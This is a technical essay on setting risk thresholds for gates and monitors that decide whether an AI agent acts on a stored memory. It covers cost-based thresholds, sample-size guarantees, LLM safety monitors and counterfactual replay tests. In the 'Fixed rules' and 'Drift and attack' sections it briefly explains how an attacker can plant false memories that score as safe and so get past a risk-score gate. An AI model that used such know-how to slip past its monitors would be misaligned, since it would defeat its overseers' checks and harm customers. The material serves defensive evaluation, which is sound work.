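An agent can often check a memory before acting on it, by asking the customer or looking up a record. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this is worth doing. In its example, an address was stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72, and nothing contradicts it. The agent should send routine printed documents there unchecked but confirm the address before sending something valuable, even though a score computed from the memory alone is the same in both cases.

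Their Proposition 1 covers a single check that costs c and gives the right answer with probability r, whether the memory is true or false. The memory is false with probability p, acting on a false memory costs θ, and declining always costs κ. Under the proposition, the best decision moves from proceeding to verifying to declining without verifying as θ rises, although there may be no range of θ where verifying is best.

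Take p = 0.1, r = 0.9, κ = 5 and c = 1. The check confirms the address in 82% of cases, made up of 0.9 × 0.9 for correct addresses and 0.1 × 0.1 for false ones. A confirmed address still has a 0.01/0.82 = 1.2% chance of being false. In the other 18% of cases the check contradicts the address, which then has a 0.09/0.18 = 50% chance of being false. If the agent ships after a confirmation and declines after a contradiction, its expected cost is

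1 + 0.01θ + 0.18 × 5 = 1.9 + 0.01θ.

Shipping unchecked costs 0.1θ, and declining costs 5. Verifying is therefore cheaper than shipping unchecked once θ exceeds about 21, and cheaper than declining until θ reaches 310. The table gives expected costs in euros, assuming the agent makes the cheaper choice after seeing the check's result.

| Cost of acting on a false address (θ) | Ship unchecked | Verify first | Decline | Best decision |
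|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.50 | 2.05 | 5 | Ship |
| 50 | 5.00 | 2.40 | 5 | Verify |
| 200 | 20.00 | 3.90 | 5 | Verify |
| 350 | 35.00 | 5.40 | 5 | Decline |
| 2,000 | 200.00 | 6.00 | 5 | Decline |

The agent should stop checking when the stakes are highest because the result cannot change its decision. At €2,000, a 1.2% chance of loss costs €24 on average, so the agent should decline even if the check confirms the address. This is true for any θ above 410. Between 310 and 410, the result could change the decision, but the expected saving is less than the €1 the check costs.

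A perfect check removes the upper limit. The agent then ships only to correct addresses, so verifying costs 1 + 0.1 × 5 = €1.50 on average, whatever the parcel is worth. For r = 1, Wang and colleagues show that verification remains the best choice at arbitrarily high stakes if c < (1 − p)κ, which is €4.50 here. The check saves the cost of declining only when the address is correct, which happens with probability 1 − p. If the check costs €4.50 or more, verifying is never strictly better than both shipping and declining without a check.

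For the espresso machine, the €1 check would need to be right just over 98% of the time to beat declining. A shop with expensive goods therefore gains more from improving the check than from using a weak one more often. For example, asking customers to type the address again probably catches more errors than asking them to click "yes".

Wang and colleagues also prove that a check doesn't, on average, lower the expected loss from the planned shipment, so a developer can't value it that way. In the example, the 1.2% risk after a confirmation and the 50% risk after a contradiction still average 10% when weighted by how likely each result is. A check has value only because the agent can act differently after seeing the result. The researchers built this principle into a gate called AMV-Guard and tested it in simulated environments.

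Medicine has used the same three-way choice for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, held the stakes fixed and varied the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat without a test above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between. If blocking takes the place of treatment, the shop's costs and the 90% reliable check give these limits:

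| | Ship if p is below | Verify if p is between | Decline if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 box of coffee | 3.7% | 3.7% and 39% | 39% |
| €2,000 machine | 0.08% | 0.08% and 1.7% | 1.7% |

A gate that can ask as well as block thus needs two thresholds for each level of stakes.

The calculation assumes the check has a fixed reliability. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this assumption leads to too little testing when test results are graded, because the best cutoff for calling a result positive depends on the prior probability. Similarly, if an address lookup returns a degree of match, the shop can demand a closer match for the machine than for the coffee. A lookup that seems too unreliable to use with a fixed cutoff may then be worth using.

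### What common threshold rules assume about costs

Developers often choose thresholds without stating costs, but every threshold implies a cost ratio. Under the formula κ/(κ + θ), a threshold t on a calibrated score is right only if allowing a harmful action costs (1 − t)/t times as much as blocking a harmless one.

| Rule | Threshold on a calibrated score | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
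|---|---|---|
| Use 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maximise Youden's index | The base rate, b | (1 − b)/b |
| Maximise F1 | Half the best F1, F/2 | (2 − F)/F |
| Fix the false-alarm rate | The score where the allowance runs out | Varies with the base rate |
| Fill the review capacity | The score of the last action reviewed | Varies with the workload |

**A threshold of 0.5** gives a lost espresso machine and a needless phone call the same weight. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms, which are designed to maximize accuracy, use this threshold implicitly. It is also the default in the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, whose guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls it "most likely not optimal".

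Weighting false positives and false negatives equally can cause serious harm. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, as an example. They estimate that treating a cancer in time prevents 16 times as much harm as an unnecessary operation causes, which puts the threshold at 1/(1 + 16), or 6%. The threshold with the fewest misclassifications in their data, which counts both errors equally, was 31%. Among 1,000 patients, 410 of them with cancer, moving from 6% to 31% would spare about 140 women an unnecessary intervention but miss about 41 more cancers. At 16 to 1, the harm from those missed cancers is more than four times the benefit of the avoided interventions.

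**Youden's index** is recall minus the false-alarm rate. If a fraction b of N actions fail, blocking one more action with failure probability p adds p/(Nb) to recall and (1 − p)/(N(1 − b)) to the false-alarm rate, so the index rises only if p exceeds b. Using b as the blocking threshold treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm when the base rate b is 5%, 99 times as bad when it is 1%, and equally bad when a tester plants faults in half the actions. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that this ratio changes with the base rate and may be unrelated to the decision maker's preferences.

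**Maximising F1** has a similar problem. F1 is twice the number of correct blocks, divided by the number of blocks plus the number of would-be failures. Blocking one more action, with failure probability p, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p > F1. The threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the maximum F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for calibrated scores. F1 cannot exceed 1, so this threshold never exceeds 0.5.

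In the comparison of 1,000 actions, recalibrated score A has a best F1 of 0.6, a threshold of 0.3 and an implied cost ratio of 2.3. Score B, which gives every action a probability of 0.1, has a best F1 of 0.18 and a threshold of 0.09, so the gate blocks everything. Its implied cost ratio is 10, which is higher only because the score is worse. Lipton and colleagues prove that a score with no information always leads to blocking everything, however rare failures are. They also show that the decision on one case depends on the others in its batch. A case with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it is the riskiest in the batch, but not if most of the batch is at 0.5, where the threshold is about one third.

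Zhang and colleagues chose A-MAC's admission threshold of 0.55 to maximize F1. For a calibrated probability, the threshold that maximizes F1 is at most 0.5, so A-MAC's score is probably not a calibrated probability that a memory is worth saving, though they never claimed it was.

**A fixed false-alarm rate** limits how often the gate annoys people, which may be what a product team cares about. But the implied cost of a miss then changes with the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 5% and the lowest-risk action the gate blocks has a 20% chance of failure, so the implied cost of a miss is 4 false alarms. If the base rate falls to 1% and nothing else changes, Elkan's formula for changing base rates puts that action's risk at 4.6%. The gate still blocks the same share of harmless actions, but the implied cost of a miss rises to about 21 false alarms.

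**Review capacity** can be a constraint. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes the case where nobody can put a precise cost on setting an input aside, but only so many can be processed. If the shop's staff can check 20 orders a day, starting with the riskiest, the twentieth might have a 2% risk on a quiet day and 15% in December. Using that risk as the threshold implies that a miss costs as much as 49 needless checks on the quiet day, but fewer than 6 in December. This change can be sensible, since each check in December takes time away from a riskier order. However, the gate still needs the cost rule to decide whether to ship or hold the twenty-first order.

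### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a developer has a threshold, net benefit measures how much good the gate does at that threshold. If the gate blocks TP harmful actions and FP harmless ones out of n,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is the number of prevented failures that one false alarm offsets at threshold t. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of intervening in every case and in none. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced the method to compare medical models without a full set of cost estimates.

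For score A and the same 1,000 actions, four points on the curve are enough to see the pattern.

| Threshold | No gate | Block everything | Raw score A | Recalibrated score A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.084 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.800 | −0.020 | 0 |

At a threshold of 20%, gating on the recalibrated score gives the same net benefit as stopping about 63 harmful actions per 1,000 with no false alarms. If a needless block costs €5 and a prevented failure saves €20, the gate saves €1,250 per 1,000 actions. Gating on the raw score at this threshold blocks every action, which is worse than having no gate. At a threshold of 1%, a miss is so costly that blocking everything is the best available policy, so the score adds nothing.

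*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. A small advantage may still not justify the effort of collecting the model's inputs, which for a memory gate include the trust and conflict values that a service like Sgraal takes.

### When people disagree about the costs

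Few shops know what an annoyed customer costs them. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many false positives people would accept to find one true positive, and taking the highest and lowest sensible answers. An answer of N gives a threshold of 1/(1 + N). If the warehouse manager would accept 9 needless blocks per prevented loss and the head of customer protection would accept 49, the thresholds are 10% and 2%.

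The disagreement may not matter. Recalibrated score A has only two values, 1.25% and 45%, so the gate blocks the same 200 actions whether the threshold is 2% or 10%. With a continuous score, the choice of threshold affects only the actions scored between 2% and 10%, which are good candidates for verification. If one gate has the highest net benefit over that whole range, its score is the best one to use even if the exact threshold is undecided.

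An alternative is to set a limit on failures among the actions that proceed, then let through as many actions as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model and notes that it avoids an explicit cost of rejection. Choosing the limit still requires a judgement about costs. If the limit counts failures without weighting them by cost, it treats a lost bag of beans the same as a lost espresso machine.

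Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone must set the losses by hand when neither the environment nor a policy provides them. They recommend documenting and auditing those values, because a wrong ratio between the losses shifts the threshold between proceeding and declining without anyone noticing.

### Irreversible actions

Irreversibility affects the threshold through the costs. If the shop could always recall a misdirected espresso machine from the courier for €10, θ would be 10 instead of 2,000, and the threshold would be 0.5 instead of 0.0025. A block is often easier to undo because the parcel can leave an hour later, and κ is then only the cost of the delay.

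Sometimes, however, the intervention causes the irreversible harm. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which neurocritical patients will die in hospital. Using the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one, but nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high-risk survived to discharge. The researchers therefore warn against using the threshold to limit treatment or withdraw life support. Their net-benefit analysis left out the specific harm of wrongly predicting a death, so it could not justify either step. Similarly, if a memory gate blocks an urgent order for medicine, κ has to include the harm the delay causes the patient.

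Some losses are also hard to include in θ. Wang and colleagues note that their simulators don't capture reputational damage, delayed effects or later harm to people. They warn that a low measured harm rate could lead people to drop human oversight of irreversible actions. A developer can raise θ to allow for such losses, but each increase lowers the threshold and requires a more precise score. At a threshold of 0.0025, the gate must distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 200, and few developers have enough recorded failures to check whether it can.

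### Fixed rules and permissions

For such actions a developer may prefer a rule, for example that the agent must confirm the address with the customer before shipping anything worth over €500. A stricter option is to deny the agent permission to book these shipments at all. Neither needs a calibrated score, and staff can predict and audit their effects. They are also harder to manipulate. Someone who plants a false address may be able to lower the risk score by making the address look recent and trustworthy, but this doesn't change the price of the machine.

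The cost argument for a rule is strong too. Suppose the score gives a 0.05% chance of a false address on an order for a €2,000 machine. If the score is right, shipping unchecked costs €1 on average and using the 90% reliable check first costs €1.60, so always checking wastes 60 cents per order. But if the true chance is 1%, shipping unchecked costs €20 and checking first costs €3.54. Always checking is therefore the better policy if the score is wrong in this way for more than about 3.5% of such orders, which a developer who has barely tested the score can't rule out.

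Defenders of scores can reply that a fixed rule also contains an unexamined threshold. With the shop's costs and its check, the €500 limit is right if about 0.34% of remembered addresses are false. If 1% are false, a check is worth its cost for orders above about €171, so the rule lets through many orders that should be checked. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* similarly argues that round-number thresholds in medical guidelines are easy to remember and apply consistently, but expose patients to extra risk when the round number is far from the best one.

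A rule based on price also ignores the agent's information about the memory. If an address has a 10% chance of being false, running the 90% reliable check and shipping the machine only if it confirms the address costs €21.90 on average, including the cost of declined orders. Declining the order immediately costs €5. The rule would let the agent ship when even a rough risk score would have stopped it.

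A rule and a risk score can work together if the rule limits what the score may authorise. A high score can then stop an order below €500, but no score, however low, lets the agent skip confirmation above that amount. AMV-Guard has two related limits. It proceeds only if the expected loss is below a fixed ceiling and the chance of a loss above a set size is at most 5%, even where a high cost of declining would favour going ahead. Both limits rely on the same estimated probabilities as the rest of the gate, so they offer little protection if those estimates are wrong, whereas a price limit or a missing permission still works.

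## Setting a threshold when few outcomes have been observed

A team that uses a risk score to decide what to block needs evidence of how often the gate will be wrong, but at first it may not have seen any failures. It can enforce a price limit or a permission requirement without such a record.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop's agent has shipped n orders and none has ended in harm. If the true failure rate is p and the orders are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

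p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 clean orders, 1% after 300 and 0.3% after 1,000. A single failure among the n orders raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

This bound can help decide whether a gate is worth having. After 1,000 clean orders, the expected harm from shipping a €50 box of coffee is at most 15 cents, so no gate can save more than that per order. For a €2,000 espresso machine, the expected harm could still be as high as €6, which is more than the €5 cost of declining the order. It takes 1,197 clean orders to bring the bound below the machine's threshold of 0.25%, assuming remembered addresses are as reliable for those orders as they are for machines.

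Outcomes may well not be independent for agent memory, because an agent uses the same entry repeatedly. If 300 clean orders came from 60 regular customers who never moved, the record is closer to 60 observations than to 300, and the bound is nearer 5% than 1%. Counting distinct memories is safer than counting actions, so ten parcels lost to one bad address should count as one failure.

A clean record is also weak evidence that the gate works. If 0.5% of orders would fail and the gate blocks nothing, there is still a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 300 orders. The 3/n bound applies to the share of allowed actions that fail, not to the miss rate, which nobody can estimate without observing some failures.

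### How many failures a miss-rate guarantee takes

Suppose the team recorded the risk scores of n failures while the gate was off, so every action ran and its outcome could be observed. The team sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores, so the gate would have caught all n failures.

If 5% of all would-be failures score below q, the gate's true miss rate can exceed 5% only if the threshold is above q. That requires all n observed failures to have scored above q. Each does so with probability 0.95, so all n do with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 failures and 0.0485 for 59. With 59 failures, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%.

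A 10% bound needs 29 failures and a 1% bound needs 299. At a base rate of 2%, collecting 59 failures takes about 2,950 labelled actions, and collecting 299 takes about 14,950. The harmless actions in these totals do not tighten the bound.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either. Score A from the earlier comparison gives 0.9 to 90% of failures, and 0.3 to the other 10% and to most harmless actions. Among 59 failures, the chance that none scores 0.3 is only 0.2%, so the threshold will almost certainly be 0.3. The gate will then miss no failures, but it will be useless because it blocks every action. The team should therefore check the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold. This rate is easier to estimate than the miss rate because harmless actions are plentiful.

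### The Neyman-Pearson method

With more failures, the threshold doesn't have to be the lowest score. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show how far up the list it can go. Neyman-Pearson classification keeps the more serious kind of error below a set level and makes the other kind as rare as possible. For a gate, the method has four steps:

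1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and the acceptable chance, δ, that the true miss rate is higher.
2. Take n failures that played no part in building the score, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank r, calculate the probability of at most r − 1 successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α. A threshold at the r-th lowest score has a miss rate above α with at most this probability.
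4. Use the largest r for which the probability is no more than δ.

With α and δ both at 5%, the second-lowest score becomes available at 93 failures and the third-lowest at 124. With 300 failures the team can use the ninth-lowest. If even the lowest score doesn't meet the limit, no other observed score does, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. A team with 40 failures must accept a larger α or δ, or keep collecting. (Tong and colleagues' examples of minimum sample sizes swap two figures. The minimum is 29 for α = 10% and δ = 5%, and 45 for α = 5% and δ = 10%.)

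With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample of failures, the true miss rate is at most α. This guarantee requires past and future failures to be independent draws from the same distribution, but it holds whatever the shape of that distribution or the quality of the score.

A more obvious approach is to pick the threshold that misses 5% of the observed failures. Tong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each. It kept the true error below 5% in only about half of the datasets, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. Their own method kept the true error below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets.

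They also applied the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a killing. With the best of three classifiers, they suggest bounding the miss rate at 20%, with 90% confidence, for users who can accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. Part of the difficulty is that the method uses half of the rare cases to train the classifier, which leaves about 30 for setting the threshold. A memory score with hand-set weights needs no training, so if 60 failures had been observed, all of them could be used to set the threshold.

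Wrong labels can make the threshold too strict. If the shop records an out-of-stock order as a memory-caused failure, that order may have a very low risk score, and a threshold set at the lowest failure score would drop to match it. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that the original method becomes too conservative when labels are noisy, and corrects this by choosing a less extreme rank.

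### Guarantees that hold on average

A team with fewer than 59 failures can still get a weaker guarantee from conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. The method takes the least strict setting for which

(n / (n + 1)) × average loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. The second term treats the next case as if it will go as badly as possible. For the miss rate, the loss is 1 when the gate lets a failure through and 0 when it doesn't. If the gate would have missed m of the n observed failures, the condition becomes (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

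For a 5% target, 19 observed failures are enough if the threshold is set at the lowest of their scores. The next failure is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold.

The guarantee holds on average over all the samples of failures the team might have drawn. It assumes that past and future failures are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, which is a slightly weaker assumption than independence. It also requires a loss that never rises as the gate becomes stricter.

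The miss rate averages 5% across samples, but it can be higher for any one sample. With 19 failures, the true miss rate is above 5% in 38% of samples. With 59, the method sets the threshold at the third-lowest score, and the true miss rate is above 5% in 43% of samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 images for calibration and a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it was probably above 10% in many splits.

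A company that calibrates separate gates for hundreds of shops might accept a guarantee that holds on average across them. The coffee shop calibrates one gate on one sample, so the Neyman-Pearson guarantee is more useful to it.

### Limiting failures among allowed actions

A team may want to limit the share of allowed actions that fail, rather than the miss rate. This share can rise when the gate becomes stricter. If a gate allows ten actions and one fails, the share is 10%. If a lower threshold then blocks five of the harmless actions, the share rises to 20%.

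Conformal risk control loses its guarantee when a stricter setting can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the actual risk can then come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) identifies stability as the missing condition. The original proof shows that the choice of threshold is stable if the loss never rises as the setting gets stricter, and that this stability keeps the risk under control. Another procedure can therefore have a guarantee if its stability can be shown separately.

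*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the problem by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate thresholds without using the outcomes reserved for the test.
2. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that its risk is above α.
3. Calculate a p-value, which is the chance of results at least as good as those observed if the risk were exactly α.
4. Correct for the number of candidates, keep those that pass, and choose any of them, such as the one that blocks least.

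With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a risk of at most α, so the team can choose any of them. The method assumes independent data from the same distribution as future actions. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the method works regardless of the underlying model's quality.

The correction requires more data. To show at 95% confidence that at most 2% of allowed actions fail, a team with one threshold fixed in advance needs 149 allowed actions without a failure. With 20 candidates and the simplest correction, which divides δ by 20, the team needs 297 for a threshold to pass. It can avoid collecting the extra data by testing the candidates in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stopping at the first that doesn't pass, but one unlucky failure early on then ends the search.

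*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses stability to calibrate a threshold that limits errors among the answers a language model gives instead of abstaining. An earlier method picked the most lenient threshold that met the error target in the sample, with a small correction. The paper disproves that method's claimed guarantee by constructing a case with 25 calibration examples and a 20% target in which the method has an error rate of 20.8%.

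The replacement method uses separate data to certify a cautious starting threshold, then relaxes it by a limited number of ranks. In the better of its two versions, the starting threshold's safety margin must cover the most error that the extra answers admitted by relaxing it could add. The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence over the data used to certify the starting threshold, the error rate stays within the target on average over the later calibration data.

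The researchers tested this on three question-answering datasets with four models, repeating each experiment 100 times. For one model on CommonsenseQA with a 20% error target, the new method's starting threshold accepted 67.3% of answers. Its better version accepted 77.5%, with an error rate of 7.8%. The earlier method accepted nearly all answers, with an error rate of 16.0%. The better version therefore rejected about 22% more of the answers to keep errors below a target that the earlier method had already met. For some other models, the earlier method's error rate exceeded 20%, but never 20.23%. On TriviaQA, where the safety margins were smaller, the starting threshold accepted no answers for any of the four models.

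Variants of Learn then Test accepted more answers than the better version of the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so Learn then Test looks like the better starting point for a memory gate. The amount of data is another obstacle to using the new method, which used between 1,546 and 6,572 labelled answers per dataset.

### The cost of searching for the best threshold

A threshold looks better than it is when it is tested on the same outcomes used to choose it. Suppose a team has observed 20 failures and accepts a 5% miss rate, so it sets the threshold at the second-lowest score among those failures. The gate misses 1 of those 20, or 5%. Across many such samples, the true miss rate averages 2/21, or 9.5%, and exceeds 5% in 74% of samples.

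Searching over the score's weights as well, as A-MAC did, can make the problem worse. If 20 formulas each had a true miss rate of 10% and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of them caught all 20 failures would be 93%. Formulas tested on the same failures share many errors, so the real chance is lower, but the best-performing formula will still tend to look better than it is. Testing that formula once on failures not used in the search gives an unbiased estimate of its miss rate.

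Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, ran such a search for a gate on the steps in an agent workflow. A planner, two executors, a verifier and a summariser work through maths, multiple-choice and coding tasks. A controller decides when to skip the verifier or the summariser to save computation. The researchers ran each task with and without these steps, so they knew when skipping one made the result worse.

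The candidate thresholds ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A threshold qualified only if skipping had made no calibration result worse and the Wilson upper bound on the rate of worse results, at 80% confidence, was at most 15%. The Wilson bound approximates the exact binomial calculation. When the calibration data came from several sources, such as random seeds or task groups, some versions required each source to pass separately. This prevents good results in one source from hiding bad ones in another.

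For 50 clean tasks, the Wilson bound is 1.4% and the exact 80% bound is 3.2%, which rises to 8.9% after correcting for 21 thresholds. The threshold would still have qualified, but mainly because the 15% limit is lenient. Under the Wilson bound, five clean tasks are enough to meet that limit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't account for the search over thresholds or for changes in the data.

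On held-out tasks with the Qwen2.5-7B model, the controller saved between 8.6% and 31.2% of tokens, and only one result in 1,000 got worse. This is better evidence than the calibration bounds, which can be too low. On the coding tasks, skipping the verifier had done no damage in 150 calibration tasks, for a Wilson bound of 0.5%, but always skipping it on one new set of 100 tasks made two results worse. The exact 95% bound for 150 tasks without damage is 2.0%, which would have been a better indication of the risk. In both failures, the two executors had written the same faulty program, which the verifier would have repaired. Adding a rule that both programs must pass the visible tests blocked both skips.

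### One threshold against more elaborate monitors

A team with little data may wonder whether a more complex gate would use it better. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a monitor that uses a single threshold with a more complex one, e-valuator. Both follow a language model's output step by step, using a second model's estimate of the probability that the output is safe or correct. The simple monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. E-valuator trains a separate estimator for each step and combines their results in a running statistical test.

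The researchers calibrated the simple monitor's false-alarm rate in two ways, by conformal risk control and by a method that gives a high-probability guarantee. The main test used maths problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B 26%. Both versions of the simple monitor kept false alarms within their limits. One version of e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. The other version detected about as many wrong solutions as the simple monitor with the high-probability guarantee. The simple monitor raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution.

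The quality of the score mattered more than the method for setting the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when they used a dedicated checking model, but about half when they used Mistral's own token probabilities. Monitors detected close to 100% of harmful content in one dataset with a checker trained for the task, and less than 80% in another with a general-purpose checker.

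The simple monitor can also limit the miss rate, which e-valuator cannot. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated it on wrong solutions only, and it met its miss-rate targets, though strict targets caused many false alarms. Because only wrong solutions count, calibration requires more solutions from a model that makes fewer mistakes. Collecting 59 wrong solutions would take about 590 solutions from Claude and 80 from Mistral.

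### Sample sizes from medicine

Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for clinical prediction models. With 200 failures, the ratio of observed to predicted failures has a 95% margin of error of about 14%, compared with about 44% with 20.

This minimum is more than a miss-rate guarantee needs, since 59 failures are enough for a 5% bound, but it can be far too small for a gate with a very low threshold. The espresso machine's threshold is 0.25%, so the shop needs to know whether actions scored near 0.25% really fail that often. Even 4,000 such actions would contain only about 10 failures, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.12% to 0.46%. If a block costs €5, the lower rate would justify shipping machines worth up to about €4,200 unchecked, and the higher rate only those worth up to about €1,100, so the shop still couldn't tell whether to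 block a €2,000 machine.

It is better to start from the decision and calculate how many outcomes are needed to make it. For coffee at a threshold of 10%, 200 failures spread over the range of scores may be plenty. For the machine, the fixed rule from the previous section is probably easier to defend than any calibration curve.

### What 0, 20, 60 and 300 failures support

The table assumes a base rate of 2% and independent failures. The middle columns are for a threshold at the lowest failure score.

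| Observed failures | Labelled actions needed | Average miss rate | 95% upper bound on miss rate | Highest rank that keeps the 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Unknown | 100% | None |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 13.9% | None |
| 60 | 3,000 | 1.6% | 4.9% | Lowest |
| 300 | 15,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% | Ninth-lowest |

If the team has observed no failures, it can justify an upper bound on how often allowed actions fail, but it cannot support any claim about the score. It can use fixed rules to decide which actions to block and use the score to decide which actions people check first, as long as it presents that ranking as a guess.

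Twenty observed failures are enough to support the claim that the gate catches at least 86% of failures like them. They also support a claim of a 5% miss rate, but only as an average. A team can't simply add simulated failures to enlarge the sample, because the guarantee covers only failures that arise in the same way as those in the sample.

With 60 observed failures, the team can set the threshold at the lowest failure score and claim with 95% confidence that the gate misses at most 5% of failures. If that score comes from an unusual case and makes the gate block far too much, the team may be tempted to use the second-lowest score instead. That raises the bound to 7.7%, which is valid only if the team decided to use the second-lowest score before seeing the scores.

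With 300 failures, the team can choose between a 1% bound on the miss rate with more false alarms and a 5% bound with fewer. It could instead split the failures among five memory types, with 60 each, and claim a miss rate of at most 5% for each type separately. To be 95% confident that all five claims are true, it would need 90 failures of each type, or 450 in total.

### Drift and attack

All these guarantees assume that future failures resemble past ones. Critics can fairly object that this assumption is likely to fail when the gate matters most. For example, a new version of the model that extracts memories might make different mistakes, or an attacker can look for false entries that score as safe.

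The objection is decisive for attacks, because even 300 accidental failures give no upper bound on the miss rate for planted memories. An attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to changes in the data and to adversarial risks, but any such extension has to assume something about what can change. For actions that an attacker would want to trigger, permissions and fixed rules are a sounder defence than a risk-score threshold.

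Gradual drift does more limited damage. Suppose a share ε of future failures are of a new kind and the gate misses all of them, while the rest are like the old ones. The miss rate is then at most

(1 − ε)α + ε.

If α is 5% and a tenth of failures are new, the miss rate is at most 14.5%. This limit is nearly three times α, but the gate still catches most failures.

The team can also check for drift by continuing to label a random sample of actions, including blocked ones. At a 2% base rate, 1,000 labelled actions contain about 20 failures. A gate with a 5% miss rate would miss four or more of them 1.6% of the time, whereas a gate whose miss rate had risen to 20% would miss four on average, so four or more misses would suggest drift. A team that repeats this test every week will eventually get a false warning. Schirmer and colleagues point to sequential tests that allow for repeated checks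 during use, and some of these tests need no labels.

The team shouldn't wait for such a test after a known change. If only the score's formula has changed, the team can rescore the old failures and use them to set a new threshold, provided nobody used those failures to tune the new formula. If the model that extracts memories has changed, the new model may cause different failures, so the team has to restart its count from zero.

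## Experiments that alter memories and measure the effect

A team that has to restart its count can collect failures faster by causing them. In a simulated shop, the team can store a wrong address in the agent's memory, let the agent book the courier, and see whether the parcel arrives. It can then reset the simulation to just before the booking, correct the address, and run the order again. If the parcel gets lost the first time and arrives the second time, the wrong address caused the loss. A delivery log doesn't allow this comparison because it contains only one of the two runs.

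Researchers call this method counterfactual replay. It is the most direct test of whether a memory caused a failure, and it can produce hundreds of labelled failures in days. But the researchers choose the number and kind of faults to plant, so the results are limited evidence about ordinary use.

### AMV-Guard's planted changes

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard, the gate based on their analysis of when verification pays, in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an assistant sends messages and changes phone settings. They created each test case in four steps:

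1. The agent works through a session and stores only facts that it saw through a tool or heard from the user.
2. The researchers save the state and change the simulated world without telling the agent, for example by changing a contact's number.
3. The agent plans from memory until it proposes an action with consequences. The researchers freeze that action.
4. They execute it and read the outcome from the state of the simulator, so no language model has to judge what happened.

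To find out which facts an action depends on, the experiments start from a state in which the action works, change one fact at a time and check whether the outcome changes. They also change facts in pairs, since changing two facts together can alter the outcome even when changing either one alone does not.

The 3,520 cases fall into ten families. In some, nothing changes or only an irrelevant fact does. In others, a relevant fact changes and the checks are missing, noisy or contradictory. In one family, a correct memory has a low trust value or a false one has a high value. The two families that change two facts at once occur only in the training data, so the 640 test cases cover only the other eight.

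Without a gate, 66.67% of the test actions do harm. That rate follows from the design, because five of the eight families always change a fact that matters and a sixth sometimes does.

| Policy | Harmful executions | Safe recall | Coverage | Average checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 66.67% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 100% | 62.67% | 1.98 |
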